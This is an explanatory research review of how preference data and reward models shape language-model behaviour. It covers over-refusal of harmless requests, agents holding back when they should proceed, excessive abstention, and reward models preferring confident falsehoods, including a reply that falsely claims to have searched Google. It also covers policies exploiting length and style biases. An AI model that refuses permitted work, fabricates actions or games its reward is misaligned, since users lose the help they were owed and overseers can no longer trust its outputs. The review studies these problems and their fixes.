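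The rewritten answers were rarely evasive either, so a model of that size could decline thoughtfully when told to. This counts against inability as the main cause of the evasiveness, although Anthropic had improved its underlying models since the earlier work. The new method changed both the replies and the judge, so its success doesn't show how much each had contributed to the problem. After too much training, the new assistant also developed a habit similar to the therapy advice, adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction.

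Human workers still compared the finished models, but were now told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The helpful-and-harmless model's lead in harmlessness over the purely helpful model was much smaller than in the earlier paper, which *Constitutional AI* attributes to the penalty on evasiveness. The company that supplied the workers had also changed, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that much of the earlier lead depended on what workers were asked to judge. The instruction applied only to these tests, and the human harmlessness labels used for training still came from the earlier period.

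OpenAI later built a preference for better refusals into the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used for GPT-5, in which the reward for a reply is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ falls with the severity of any violation of OpenAI's content policy. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it supports the user in another way, for instance by explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives. With invented scores for three replies to a dangerous request, the difference from the 2022 labels looks like this:

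| Reply | Judged by harm alone | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full instructions | Worst | 0 × 0.9 = 0 |
| "I can't answer that" | Best or equal best | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Explains the refusal and offers a safe alternative | At most equal best | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

Safe-completion training is close to rewarding the hostage negotiator. To test it, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's replies safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

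On openly malicious prompts, an automated grader rated helpfulness more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the grading rules, which give any flat refusal the lowest rating. The human comparisons don't have this problem. They are the best evidence that what developers reward matters independently of a model's abilities, because the two versions started with the same abilities.

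Research since then has continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but steers its wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Refusals in 2026

Current models still refuse harmless requests, but the rate depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic reports very low rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But on cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused harmless ones more often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

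Such claims are difficult to compare because, as *RefusalBench* (2026) notes after testing 19 models on biology prompts, developers who claim fewer false refusals on scientific tasks have no shared evidence base. Models can also be too cautious when they act instead of answering. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action or hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back.

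We can't tell from these rates whether old preference data are responsible, partly because Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that screen for risky uses and block them, in some products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that one outside tester saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and another saw it hand about 8% of tasks to an older model. Anthropic reduced mistaken blocks in Fable 5.1 but deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so some harmless requests still fail.

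### Old refusal labels on newer models

No published study appears to have directly tested whether refusal preferences from a weak model mislead a stronger one, though two experiments come fairly close. A direct test would train the same strong policy on two sets of pairs, one from the weak model and one from the strong model, with the same workers answering the same question about both.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained a helpful-and-harmless assistant on the old human labels as a comparison for their new method, starting from one of their improved language models. Late in training, human workers rated the assistant as less harmless, but its replies became less harmful over the same training according to a separate model that estimated absolute harm. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming increasingly evasive, which the workers' new instructions told them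 to mark down.

One would expect this decline if the old labels rewarded evasion and the policy kept getting better at it. But the workers were now applying a different standard from the one used for the old labels, which would produce the same decline even if the model had not improved. The experiment also included neither a weaker policy trained on the same data nor fresh human labels for comparison.

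The other experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that safety data can become outdated as guidelines change in response to more capable models or new user behaviour. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues consider outright refusal appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4 but too crude for newer ones. Mu and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model built on "outdated safety data", and the policy often refused harmless requests. Adding rewards for following explicit rules cut these refusals by 10% and improved safety.

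The age of the data may not have been the cause, because a policy trained with newly labelled data had the same problem. For that data, experienced workers followed detailed guidelines and could prompt a capable model to write perfect refusals. The final policy still refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 2% for a policy trained only on helpfulness data.

An earlier run with the new labels had gone much further, refusing every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model having seen too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, even though workers had been told to collect varied replies and the model could decline well.

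## Answering or saying "I don't know"

Whether a model should respond "I don't know" depends on what the model has learned, so the right response to the same question can change when a better model replaces an older one. Refusing harmful requests is different because the right response depends mostly on the request.

Suppose a grader awards +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect this score from answering:

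$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right 30% of the time would average −0.4 points by answering and should abstain, while a successor that is right 80% of the time would average +0.6 and should answer. The break-even point is 50%, and it rises with the penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

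*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, gives a model a positive score only if its right answers outnumber its wrong ones. Many older benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the most widely used also give no credit for abstaining, so a guess never scores worse than saying "I don't know".

A training target that tells the weaker model to abstain on a question is therefore wrong for its stronger successor, which loses an average of 0.6 points each time it abstains if it learns from that target. A preference pair stays correct for longer. If "I don't know" was preferred to the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that label is correct for any later model too, because the claim is false.

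Such pairs can still teach the wrong rule, as in the copying example. Suppose each pair contains an answer and an abstention, and the labeler always prefers a correct answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. A reward model that can detect abstentions but can't tell whether an answer is true learns only how often abstaining wins. Abstaining wins 70% of the time on the weaker model's pairs, so the reward model gives abstentions a bonus of +0.85. It wins 20% of the time on the successor's pairs, so the bonus is −1.39. The sign changes at $p = 0.5$, the same break-even point as before.

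By the formula for the best policy, a successor that abstained on 10% of questions before training would abstain on about 38% after developers trained it against the old reward model with $\beta = 0.5$. If it abstained equally often on questions it would get right and wrong, its average score would drop from 0.54 to 0.37. If developers instead used the bonus from its own pairs, it would abstain on less than 1% of questions and score almost 0.60.

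*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that labelers can't tell whether a model was unable to answer or could have answered but chose an "Unknown" option, so both kinds of abstention earn the same reward.

### Writing refusals from a model's own mistakes

Meta dealt with this dependence directly when it tuned its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. Its developers wanted tuning to make a model "know what it knows" rather than teach it new facts, so they first tested the model's knowledge:

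1. They took a passage from the text used in the model's initial training.
2. They prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. They sampled several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Llama 3 graded the answers for correctness, using the passage as a reference.
5. Llama 3 also graded how informative the answers were.
6. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as training data.

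The fifth step presumably separates invented facts from vague answers that do little harm. Meta also collected a small amount of labelled data on sensitive topics, because the original passages are sometimes wrong.

Another model could reuse the passages and questions, but not the refusals, because they depend on the answers sampled in the third step. A stronger model trained on the old refusals would learn to decline questions it can answer. With a weaker model, the data would encourage it to answer questions that only the original model got right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *TruthRL* how harmful this can be. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions, whether or not it knew them. On new questions from the same benchmark, its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and its correct answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%.

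*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method that separates the facts from the model's confidence in them. The model answers each training question once, then is trained on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. For a better model, the correct answer is still valid and only the statement of confidence may need changing. But one attempt is a noisy test, because a model that gets a question right only 30% of the time still has a 30% chance of getting the label "I am sure".

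Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the test that doesn't need the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question, ranks the questions by how much the answers vary, and marks the top half as unsure. Rerunning this on a better model would change which questions are marked as unsure, but the share would still be half.

### Borrowing another model's "I don't know" labels

No published experiment appears to have trained a stronger or weaker version of a model on the original model's abstention data. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, training one model on labels from two others.

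They asked Llama 2 7B, a Meta chat model, each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times. If all ten answers were right, they counted the question as known and used one of those answers as the training target. Otherwise, the target was a statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They repeated the labelling with two models of similar size from other companies, Mistral and Baichuan, and trained copies of Llama 2 on each set of labels. The table shows the results as percentages of all test questions:

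| Source of labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals, unknown questions | Refusals, known questions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.57 | 6.00 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 22.57 |
| Mistral | 18.35 | 3.31 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 15.04 |
| Baichuan | 8.85 | 1.71 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 7.14 |

Llama 2 could originally answer 45% of the test questions correctly. After training on its own labels, it refused to answer 43% of those, compared with 61% after training on Mistral's labels and 81% after training on Baichuan's. The other models' labels also reduced wrong answers, but too little to offset the loss of correct ones. The score under the +1, 0, −1 scheme, shown in the last column, falls by two thirds with Baichuan's labels.

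Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the large number of "I don't know" labels in the borrowed data. This suggests that the other two models reliably answered fewer of the questions than Llama 2 did, which would make the experiment resemble training a successor on its predecessor's labels. But the result could also come from too many refusals in the data, rather than refusals on the wrong questions. A comparison with equal numbers of refusals would distinguish these explanations. The models also came from different families, and they learned from target answers rather than preference pairs.

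Even Llama 2's own labels made it too cautious under the $2p-1$ rule, because a question it answered correctly nine times out of ten counted as unknown, although answering would be worth +0.8. This strict threshold would do more damage to a model whose accuracy has improved from 30% to 90% on many questions.

The same experiments suggest how much labels would have to change for a larger model. Llama 2 70B, trained on labels from its own answers, got 57.78% of the questions right, about twice the rate of the 7B model. The 7B model's labels would have marked many questions the 70B model could answer as ones to refuse, though nobody seems to have measured the effect of training on them.

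Preference pairs reduced the excessive caution. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on half of its "I don't know" data and then sampled its answers to the other half of the questions. They ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above one of the model's wrong answers for unknown questions. After DPO on these pairs, correct answers rose from 28.57% to 39.30%, while refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.19% to 38.59%. These labels would all still be correct for a later model, but the balance between the two kinds of pair would go out of date, since a better model would need fewer examples in which abstaining is ranked higher.

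The gain did not carry over to Natural Questions, a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google. The model correctly answered or rightly refused 66.51% of these questions after DPO, compared with 69.92% after training on target answers alone. DPO seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, which helped less on this set because the model knew fewer of the answers.

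Recent small models vary widely in the same way. In tests for *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on 36% of the questions it was expected to answer, whereas Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained on 6% of the questions it was expected to answer and 92% of those where it should have abstained, so a model of this size can largely avoid both errors.

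### Can labels expire during training?

Tuning can change which questions a model gets right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that "I don't know" labels therefore go out of date within a single training run, and that this is one reason models refuse too much.

To check, they briefly tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered reliably, then retested it on the rest. Among questions it had originally answered correctly less than half the time, its accuracy rose on 63–69% in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 12–23% in TriviaQA, depending on the amount of tuning. These figures overstate how many labels became outdated. For MMLU, accuracy was the probability the model assigned to the right option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counted, and random changes alone would raise it on about half of the questions.

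To fix this, Zhu and colleagues left out "I don't know" labels for questions on which accuracy was rising. Used alone, this filter improved their overall score, which weighs correct answers against wrong ones, in six of eight comparisons. But the filtered models gave fewer correct answers in all eight and generally refused more. If expired labels had been causing the unnecessary refusals, removing them should have had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that the researchers kept the ratio at four "I don't know" examples to every ordinary answer, so other refusals replaced the ones they removed.

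Wei and colleagues have the current policy produce a group of responses to each question, instead of labelling questions in advance. A correct answer receives +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average. An abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so training applies the $2p-1$ rule to the policy's current ability on each question.

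Suppose eight responses include two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.375, and training makes abstaining more likely. If the policy later gives six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average reward is +0.625 and training makes abstaining less likely, even though the reward for abstaining hasn't changed.

The reward for abstaining also gives developers some control over caution. Setting it to −0.5 lowers the break-even probability to 25%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 75%. Wei and colleagues tried both on Llama 3.1 8B, with web pages supplied to help it answer. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with a reward of zero and 33.7% with a reward of +0.5, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

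They also compared this method with DPO, using correct answers minus wrong ones as the score. Their pairs preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer if the model had never got the question right, and a correct answer to a wrong one otherwise. The averages over four benchmarks were:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct minus wrong (percentage points) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.4 | 54.1% |
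| DPO on fixed pairs | −10.1 | 51.1% |
| DPO with new pairs, round 1 | −4.4 | 48.7% |
| DPO with new pairs, round 2 | −0.1 | 45.7% |
| DPO with new pairs, round 3 | 12.6 | 31.7% |
| DPO with new pairs, round 4 | −2.0 | 42.8% |
| Rewards on current responses | 25.6 | 18.8% |

New pairs helped for three rounds, but most of the gain disappeared in the fourth. The models with new pairs had also trained for longer, so the new pairs may not explain all of the improvement. The last method used a different algorithm as well as new responses.

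Wei and colleagues tested old labels more directly in a narrower experiment. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. On those questions, they gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else, even a correct answer. The average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels not being updated as the model's knowledge changed. But when the basic reward treated abstentions as errors, the same labels raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7, so imperfect labels were evidently better than never rewarding abstention. Few labels are likely to have become outdated, because a question that a model gets wrong 256 times in a row is probably far beyond its knowledge.

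Abstention can do much more damage when it spreads to other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues tuned the model with a version of R-Tuning that replaced the answers to unknown factual questions with "I don't know", then gave it school maths problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them, although it had solved 83.0% before tuning. The model trained with rewards on its current responses abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%. The maths problems were easier for the model than its training questions, much as old questions become easier for a model after it improves.

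Research in 2026 has continued to move away from fixed labels. *KARL* (2026) makes the same criticism of labelling questions before training and instead estimates what the model knows from its responses during training.

### Rewarding confident mistakes

Preference data can also lead to the opposite error, where a model answers when it should say "I don't know." When Anthropic tested the reward model behind its 2022 assistant on comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model was confidently wrong on three. Each time, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

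In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply honestly said that the assistant didn't know and suggested Google. The other falsely claimed to have searched Google and gave a detailed explanation, but said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply.

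Anthropic's researchers had written that example themselves. They suggest that it fooled the reward model because the training data contained only samples from language models, which were unlikely to include such answers. If so, the gap would matter more as policies improved. A reward model trained on data where every mistake was clumsy could learn that polished, detailed answers are good, and then reward a later policy for polished, detailed mistakes. Three cases are too few to establish this, and a simpler explanation is possible, since "I don't know" is a poor answer to an easy question and a labeler who didn't check the numbers might also have preferred the longer reply.

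*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested for a preference for confidence more systematically. The study took answers from a standard set of comparisons and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was bad.

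The preference probably didn't come from labels on such scores, because preference datasets rarely contain the scores. The reward models may have generalised from confident wording, or inherited the preference from the language models they were built on. The experiment therefore shows a bias that training can exploit, but it doesn't show that a weak generating model caused the bias.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which is to train the reward model further on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores. The model learns to reward high confidence in answers that won their original comparison and low confidence in those that lost. On a set of maths problems, this method reduced the average gap between a Llama 3 model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

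The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the answer without its stated confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point below average, stating 90% confidence lowers its score by another 0.8 points, while stating 10% confidence raises it by 0.8 points.

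Both remedies compare an answer with other answers, not with the facts. This works if losing or below-average answers are usually wrong. Once a policy gets nearly everything right, many of those answers will be correct, and training would make the policy less confident in them.

Rewards that compare confidence with the facts don't have this problem. A Brier reward subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right, so the same reward trains the weaker model to say 30% and its successor to say 80%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that a small model trained only to be correct became overconfident, while Brier rewards produced well-calibrated confidence.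 Brier rewards require checking each answer, which is possible for maths and trivia but not for many of the open-ended questions that people judge by preference.

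## Length and style in public preference datasets

Most published research on preference learning uses a handful of public datasets in which the preferred answer is, more often than not, the longer one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that preferred answers in four datasets were on average 13% to 36% longer than rejected ones. People and OpenAI's GPT-4, which labelled two of the datasets, also favoured lists, bold text and exclamation marks.

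The preference for length could come from the generating models, if their short answers were often incomplete. Raters may also like long answers even when they say no more than short ones. Or the labels may favor length only slightly, with reward models amplifying the preference. Only the first explanation would make the data stale, because the link with length would then fade from new pairs as models improved.

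### Older and newer generating models

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two datasets by the chipmaker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters scored answers from a single 43-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For its successor, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took most of the answers from newer models, and the average answer grew from 497 to 1,493 characters. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness:

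| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop for coherence to the better models. Nearly all of their answers were coherent, so coherence no longer separated good answers from bad. The same reasoning would apply to verbosity if the older model's terse answers had often left something out. Verbosity ratings also varied about a fifth less in the new data, but by the usual correction for the narrower spread, that would have lowered the correlation only from 0.26 to about 0.21.

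Much else changed between the two datasets. The prompts went from business tasks with long attached documents to ordinary chat, and each answer had at least three raters instead of one. The correlations were also calculated across answers to different prompts, rather than between two answers to the same prompt. Nobody checked whether the short answers in HelpSteer were incomplete.

Other evidence suggests that the link between length and preference doesn't depend much on the generating model. In OpenAI's 2020 summaries, where the task stayed the same, copying predicted the labels less well as the models improved, but length did not. Anthropic's public data from 2022 came from much weaker models than today's, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers were only slightly longer and that length alone could not separate them from the rejected ones. However,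 short refusals often win in the red-teaming half of that data, which may mask a stronger link in the other half.

Comparisons between datasets also need to account for differences in their prompts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of human labels and found that most attributes mattered about equally in each. But structured formatting was relevant to 71% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and to only 20% of those from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. This is probably because people asked different questions.

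NVIDIA's two datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, produce very different reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. On ordinary chat pairs, HelpSteer and Anthropic's 2022 data gave accuracies of 93% and 94%, slightly better than HelpSteer2's 91%. On deliberately hard chat pairs, they gave 60% and 55%, while HelpSteer2 gave 80%. A rule like "longer is better" would produce this pattern if it worked on easy pairs and failed on hard ones, but noisier labels could also produce it.

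### Raters' taste

Votes from Chatbot Arena show that length still helps when the models are strong. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and in 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style. With length as the only style feature, the formula is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}\right)$$

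Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how much length helps. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens count far more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Length mattered far more than headers, bold text or lists. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by LMArena, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the one for headers. When Li and colleagues controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

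These coefficients don't separate taste from answer quality. The terms $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure each model's average quality, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the difference in quality is attributed to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more accurate.

Experiments can separate the effect of length from that of content by cutting answers short or padding them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did both, using five language models as judges. All five chose a complete answer over a shorter, cut-off one in 88% to 100% of cases. When the longer answer only added filler, Claude and GPT-4o marked it down, while the other judges tended to favour it.

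How the data is labelled also matters, as it did for refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally preferred length and formatting more strongly than people did. Yet UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, had the smallest gap in length. GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately before the scores were combined.

### How a weak signal becomes a strong one

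The early study that drew attention to length was Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three datasets whose answers had very different origins:

| Dataset | Origin of answers and labels | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | OpenAI's web-browsing model, judged by people | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
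| Stack | Forum users, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | A model told to write good or bad answers | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored barely higher after training than before, so 98% of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack policy was already close to its length limit, so it could gain less by writing longer answers.

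Length also predicts preferences in the Stack data, where people wrote the answers, so the correlation can arise without a generating model. The longer answers may have been better because they were more thorough, or voters may have been impressed by their length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, $1 - |n/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer's length $n$ is exactly $L$ tokens ($L$ was 156 for WebGPT). With OpenAI models substituting for human judges, the resulting policies beat the starting ones in 56% of comparisons for WebGPT, 59% for Stack and 64% for RLCD. Policies trained with ordinary RLHF had won 58%, 58% and 63%.

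The judges do not seem to have chosen answers for length alone. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and took the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policies. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive. The 2023 result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models, which did hardly better than a token counter, than against length as a sign of quality.

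Training the policy adds to the exaggeration. A reward model that learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would give them a bonus of only 0.23. But Singhal and colleagues used a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.04$, and by the formula for the best policy, this bonus multiplies the odds of a longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300.

The reward models contributed too. The one trained on WebGPT learned little besides length. It predicted only 61.5% of the labels correctly, and its rewards for eight answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. Reward models had low confidence on most individual training pairs, and their high-confidence errors nearly always favored the longer answer.

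A very small share of pairs is enough to teach such a rule. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing a list from a dataset, then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists in matched pairs rose from 51% to 77.5%. When policies repeatedly sampled new answers and trained on this kind of reward model's labels, their answers became more heavily formatted than those of policies trained on one fixed batch.

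### Changing one attribute at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one attribute. The five attributes were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question. A language model rewrote it to add the attribute, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, then rewrote that version to remove the attribute. Each pair consisted of the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

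Each attribute had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a large public preference dataset. Their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 13% for lists, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference between the two answers on each of the five attributes with which answer was chosen. The mean correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

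The −0.12 figure describes how readers in 2025 reacted to text that a language model had rewritten. On average, people mildly disliked such attributes when the content stayed about the same, which is evidence against a general taste for them. The figure is not direct evidence about the models that wrote the training answers, or about whether their shorter and plainer answers were worse.

The +0.36 shows that reward models learned to favour attributes that people don't, but not where they learned this. Skywork combines several datasets of responses from many models, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that language models also supplied some of its labels. Language models used as judges have biases too. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. To establish that the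 preference came from weak generating models, researchers would need to split the training pairs by generating model and fit a reward model to each part.

A third correlation, between the attributes and the labels in 2,500 of the training pairs, is more informative. If longer answers in those pairs had also been more complete, the correlation between length and people's choices should have dropped once the content was held fixed. It hardly changed, which is mild evidence that short answers in this dataset were not incomplete. The correlation for jargon did drop, perhaps because training answers with technical terms often came from models that knew the subject better, whereas jargon added by a rewriting model doesn't reflect extra knowledge.

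The reward models' choices also make their preferences look stronger than they are. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this would give lists a bonus of 0.64 and pick the list in every pair that differed only in list use. When only one answer used jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. That gives a bonus of only 0.18, but it would still decide every pair that differed only in jargon. A reward model can therefore fit the training labels well and still look extreme in this test.

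### Recognising which model wrote an answer

Many public datasets compare answers from models of unequal strength, which gives reward models another shortcut. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on 25 subsets of PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. If reward models predict a pair correctly only when it was in their training subset, they have memorised it instead of learning a rule that covers it.

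In PRISM, the models that wrote the answers were among the strongest predictors of whether a reward model memorised a pair. Reward models that had not been trained on a pair did much worse on it when the answer from a generally popular model had lost. Their input did not include the models' names, so they must have treated writing style as a sign of quality. They also gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that complied with the request, and had to memorise the exceptions, including some pairs where the preferred answer was a single word.

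This kind of shortcut would become less accurate with later models. If the weaker models in a dataset wrote short, plain answers and the stronger ones wrote long, structured ones, a later policy that wrote excellent answers in a short, plain style would score lower because its answers resembled those of the weaker models. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this. Their findings are associations in reward models of about a billion parameters, though a larger model gave similar results.

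The shortcut may be large where the generators differ a lot. For AI-generated video, *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that on several public benchmarks, knowing which two models generated the videos is enough to predict 74% to 78% of human preferences. On one of these benchmarks, the weakest generator wins 17% of its comparisons and the strongest wins 81%. Taking both answers from the same model removes this shortcut, but not the one based on length.

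### Repairs that need no new policy samples

Developers can try to remove an unwanted preference using only the pairs they have. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model to produce two scores, one for quality ($r_c$) and one for the attribute ($r_a$). Their sum has to predict the labels in the usual way, while an extra loss pushes them apart:

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \big|\operatorname{corr}(r_c, n)\big| - \operatorname{corr}(r_a, n)$$

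Here $n$ is the length of each answer in a batch. The loss is smallest when $r_a$ follows length closely and $r_c$ doesn't correlate with it at all. Developers then discard $r_a$ and train the policy on $r_c$.

Zhang and colleagues extended the method to formatting by using $n$ to count bold words or list items. Their ordinary reward model scored the bold version higher in 89% of matched pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. With the extra loss, these figures fell to 50.5% and 53%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. At first the method reduced accuracy, because bold text was so rare that many batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. They solved this by regrouping the pairs and skipping the extra loss for batches without the attribute.

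Filtering is simpler but wastes data. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 71% to 64%. Singhal and colleagues instead discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers were 148 tokens long instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

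Altered pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, added it to the losing answer, and kept the label. Further training on these pairs cut disagreement with people by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. Disagreement rose by 4 to 5 points for lists and sycophancy. This rise is understandable because the attribute appeared only in the losing answer, so the model learned that it was bad rather than irrelevant. The ties that Moya and colleagues used avoid this problem because the attribute predicts nothing in them.

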